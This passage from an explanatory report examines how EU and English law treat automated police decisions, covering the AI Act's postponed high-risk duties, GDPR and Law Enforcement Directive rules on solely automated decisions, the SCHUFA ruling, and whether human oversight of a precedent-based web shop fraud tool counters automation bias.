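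None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026:

| System | Date of application |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is part of a regulated product (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk, for use by public authorities, and already in service when the rules start to apply | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |

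The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, standards bodies had by then published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Under a weaker duty that already applies, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, which could include teaching them about automation bias.

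It is unclear whether the police tools count as high-risk. Annex III covers law enforcement, as the National Law Review notes, but only for listed uses, such as assessing the reliability of evidence or the risk that a person will offend. The web shop tool assesses shops, and the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work. A tool built on rules and precedents can still fall under the Act, since the 2026 amendments mention symbolic AI and expert systems among the types that official assessors may have to examine. If the tools are high-risk and their design stays much the same, the police have until August 2030 to comply.

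### When is a decision really automated?

EU data protection law already restricts automated police decisions. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A law may permit such decisions if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention.

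Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a similar rule for most other organisations, such as a driving-licence office. It gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is based on a contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, people must be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

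Whether the law applies depends largely on the word "solely". Ruschemeier and Hondrich object that the law divides decisions into fully automated and human ones, without accounting for what psychologists know about how people approve automated advice. European data protection authorities have tried to address this with guidelines that require more than token oversight, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

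In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A lender had refused somebody credit after receiving such a score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court reasoned that people would lose protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because the lender usually cannot explain the score, and the company that can explain it would not be required to.

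The web shop tool is part of a similar chain. Because SIDN acts on what the police tell it, the analyst is the only person who examines the case. If analysts approved whatever the tool advised, a trader could argue that the tool had made the decision. The argument might fail, because the SCHUFA ruling concerned credit scores and interpreted the GDPR, and a court would have to extend its reasoning to the Law Enforcement Directive. Both laws also protect people, not companies, so a sole trader would have a better claim than a large retailer.

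### How a court could examine deference

English law has no special rule on automation bias, but people can ask a court to review whether a public body decided lawfully. Kazim and Tomlinson identify existing grounds that could apply, though courts had not yet used them for this purpose when they wrote:

- **Relevant considerations.** An official who looks only at the system's output may ignore something that the law requires them to consider. An official who uses the output for a purpose it was not designed for may rely on something irrelevant.
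- **Fettering discretion.** An official with a power to choose must actually exercise it. In the 1970 case that Kazim and Tomlinson cite, *Lavender*, a planning minister had refused permission for gravel extraction because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the decision, since in effect the other minister had made it.
- **Duty of inquiry.** An official must take reasonable steps to learn the relevant facts, and relying too heavily on a system may mean that they did not.

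Poama and Fosch-Villaronga (2025), in *AI bias*, describe the same problem more generally. They say excessive deference can either restrict an official's discretion or give authority to a system that has no right to it.

Showing that an official ignored a fact is much easier than showing why. If an analyst called a shop fraudulent despite proof of delivery in the file, a court could find fault without mentioning automation bias. A claim that analysts approve everything the tool recommends would need evidence about many decisions. Kazim and Tomlinson point out that such a habit is most likely to show up in administrative data, which the government may not collect in enough detail or publish. Regular audits of override rates would produce that evidence, but the police would have a reason not to want it, because it could support a legal challenge against them.

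Relying on precedents could also limit an analyst's discretion. English law generally lets officials follow a policy as long as they remain willing to consider an exception. An analyst can safely follow shop A because the cases are comparable, but one who follows it because they believe the tool allows no other outcome is closer to the minister in *Lavender*. The web shop tool lets analysts add a factor or revise the case base, but this protects their discretion only if they know about these options and have time to use them.

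### Does a duty of oversight shift the blame?

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that they wrongly assume people can catch an algorithm's errors. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't. Requiring a reviewer then makes a faulty algorithm look safe and lets the agency and the vendor blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it.

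An analyst who has two minutes to review a shop cannot make a test payment that takes thirty. If the shop turns out to be fraudulent, the analyst's approval will still be on record. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call this automation bias. They discuss a military targeting system whose analysts reportedly spent only seconds on some targets, and argue that if the analysts had no time to verify anything, the fault lies in how the organisation used the system. They also observe that an organisation can discourage disagreement without forbidding it, for example by requiring a long justification for each override and none for an approval.

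They reply to the sceptics that oversight can work if the reviewer has the authority, expertise, awareness of the situation and time to exercise judgement. The hotline workers in Allegheny County had much of this. They corrected for many of the wrong scores but still followed most of the false "mandatory" labels, so their review was useful but not reliable, even under good conditions.

Green's position and this reply are closer than they seem, since both make the value of oversight depend on measurable facts about a particular workplace. Green is more convincing about who should have to prove that value, because an agency can plant errors and independently check a sample of decisions, and a person who loses a business because of a wrong decision cannot.

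### What the tool can supply and what the organisation must add

A precedent-based tool can meet some of the duties in Article 14 through its design. The others depend on the police.

| Duty | What the tool can supply | What the organisation must add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system and notice malfunctions | Rules, precedents and recorded facts that analysts can inspect | Training, and error rates from independent checks |
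| Remain aware of automation bias | Prompts for manual checks, and an "undecided" status | Feedback from planted errors and audits |
| Interpret the output correctly | The precedent and the facts behind the advice | An explanation that "stable" does not mean "correct" |
| Disregard or override the output | A way to correct facts, add factors and revise the case base | Authority to disagree, and no penalty for doing so |
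| Stop using the system | Advice that takes effect only if a person acts on it | Staff who can still judge a shop without it |

Precedents help most with interpretation, because an analyst can trace the advice to a particular shop and its facts, which most statistical scores don't allow. The design also gives analysts the right to override the advice, but overriding takes more work than agreeing, as the options for dealing with shop A showed. The police would have to allow time for that work when they set workloads.
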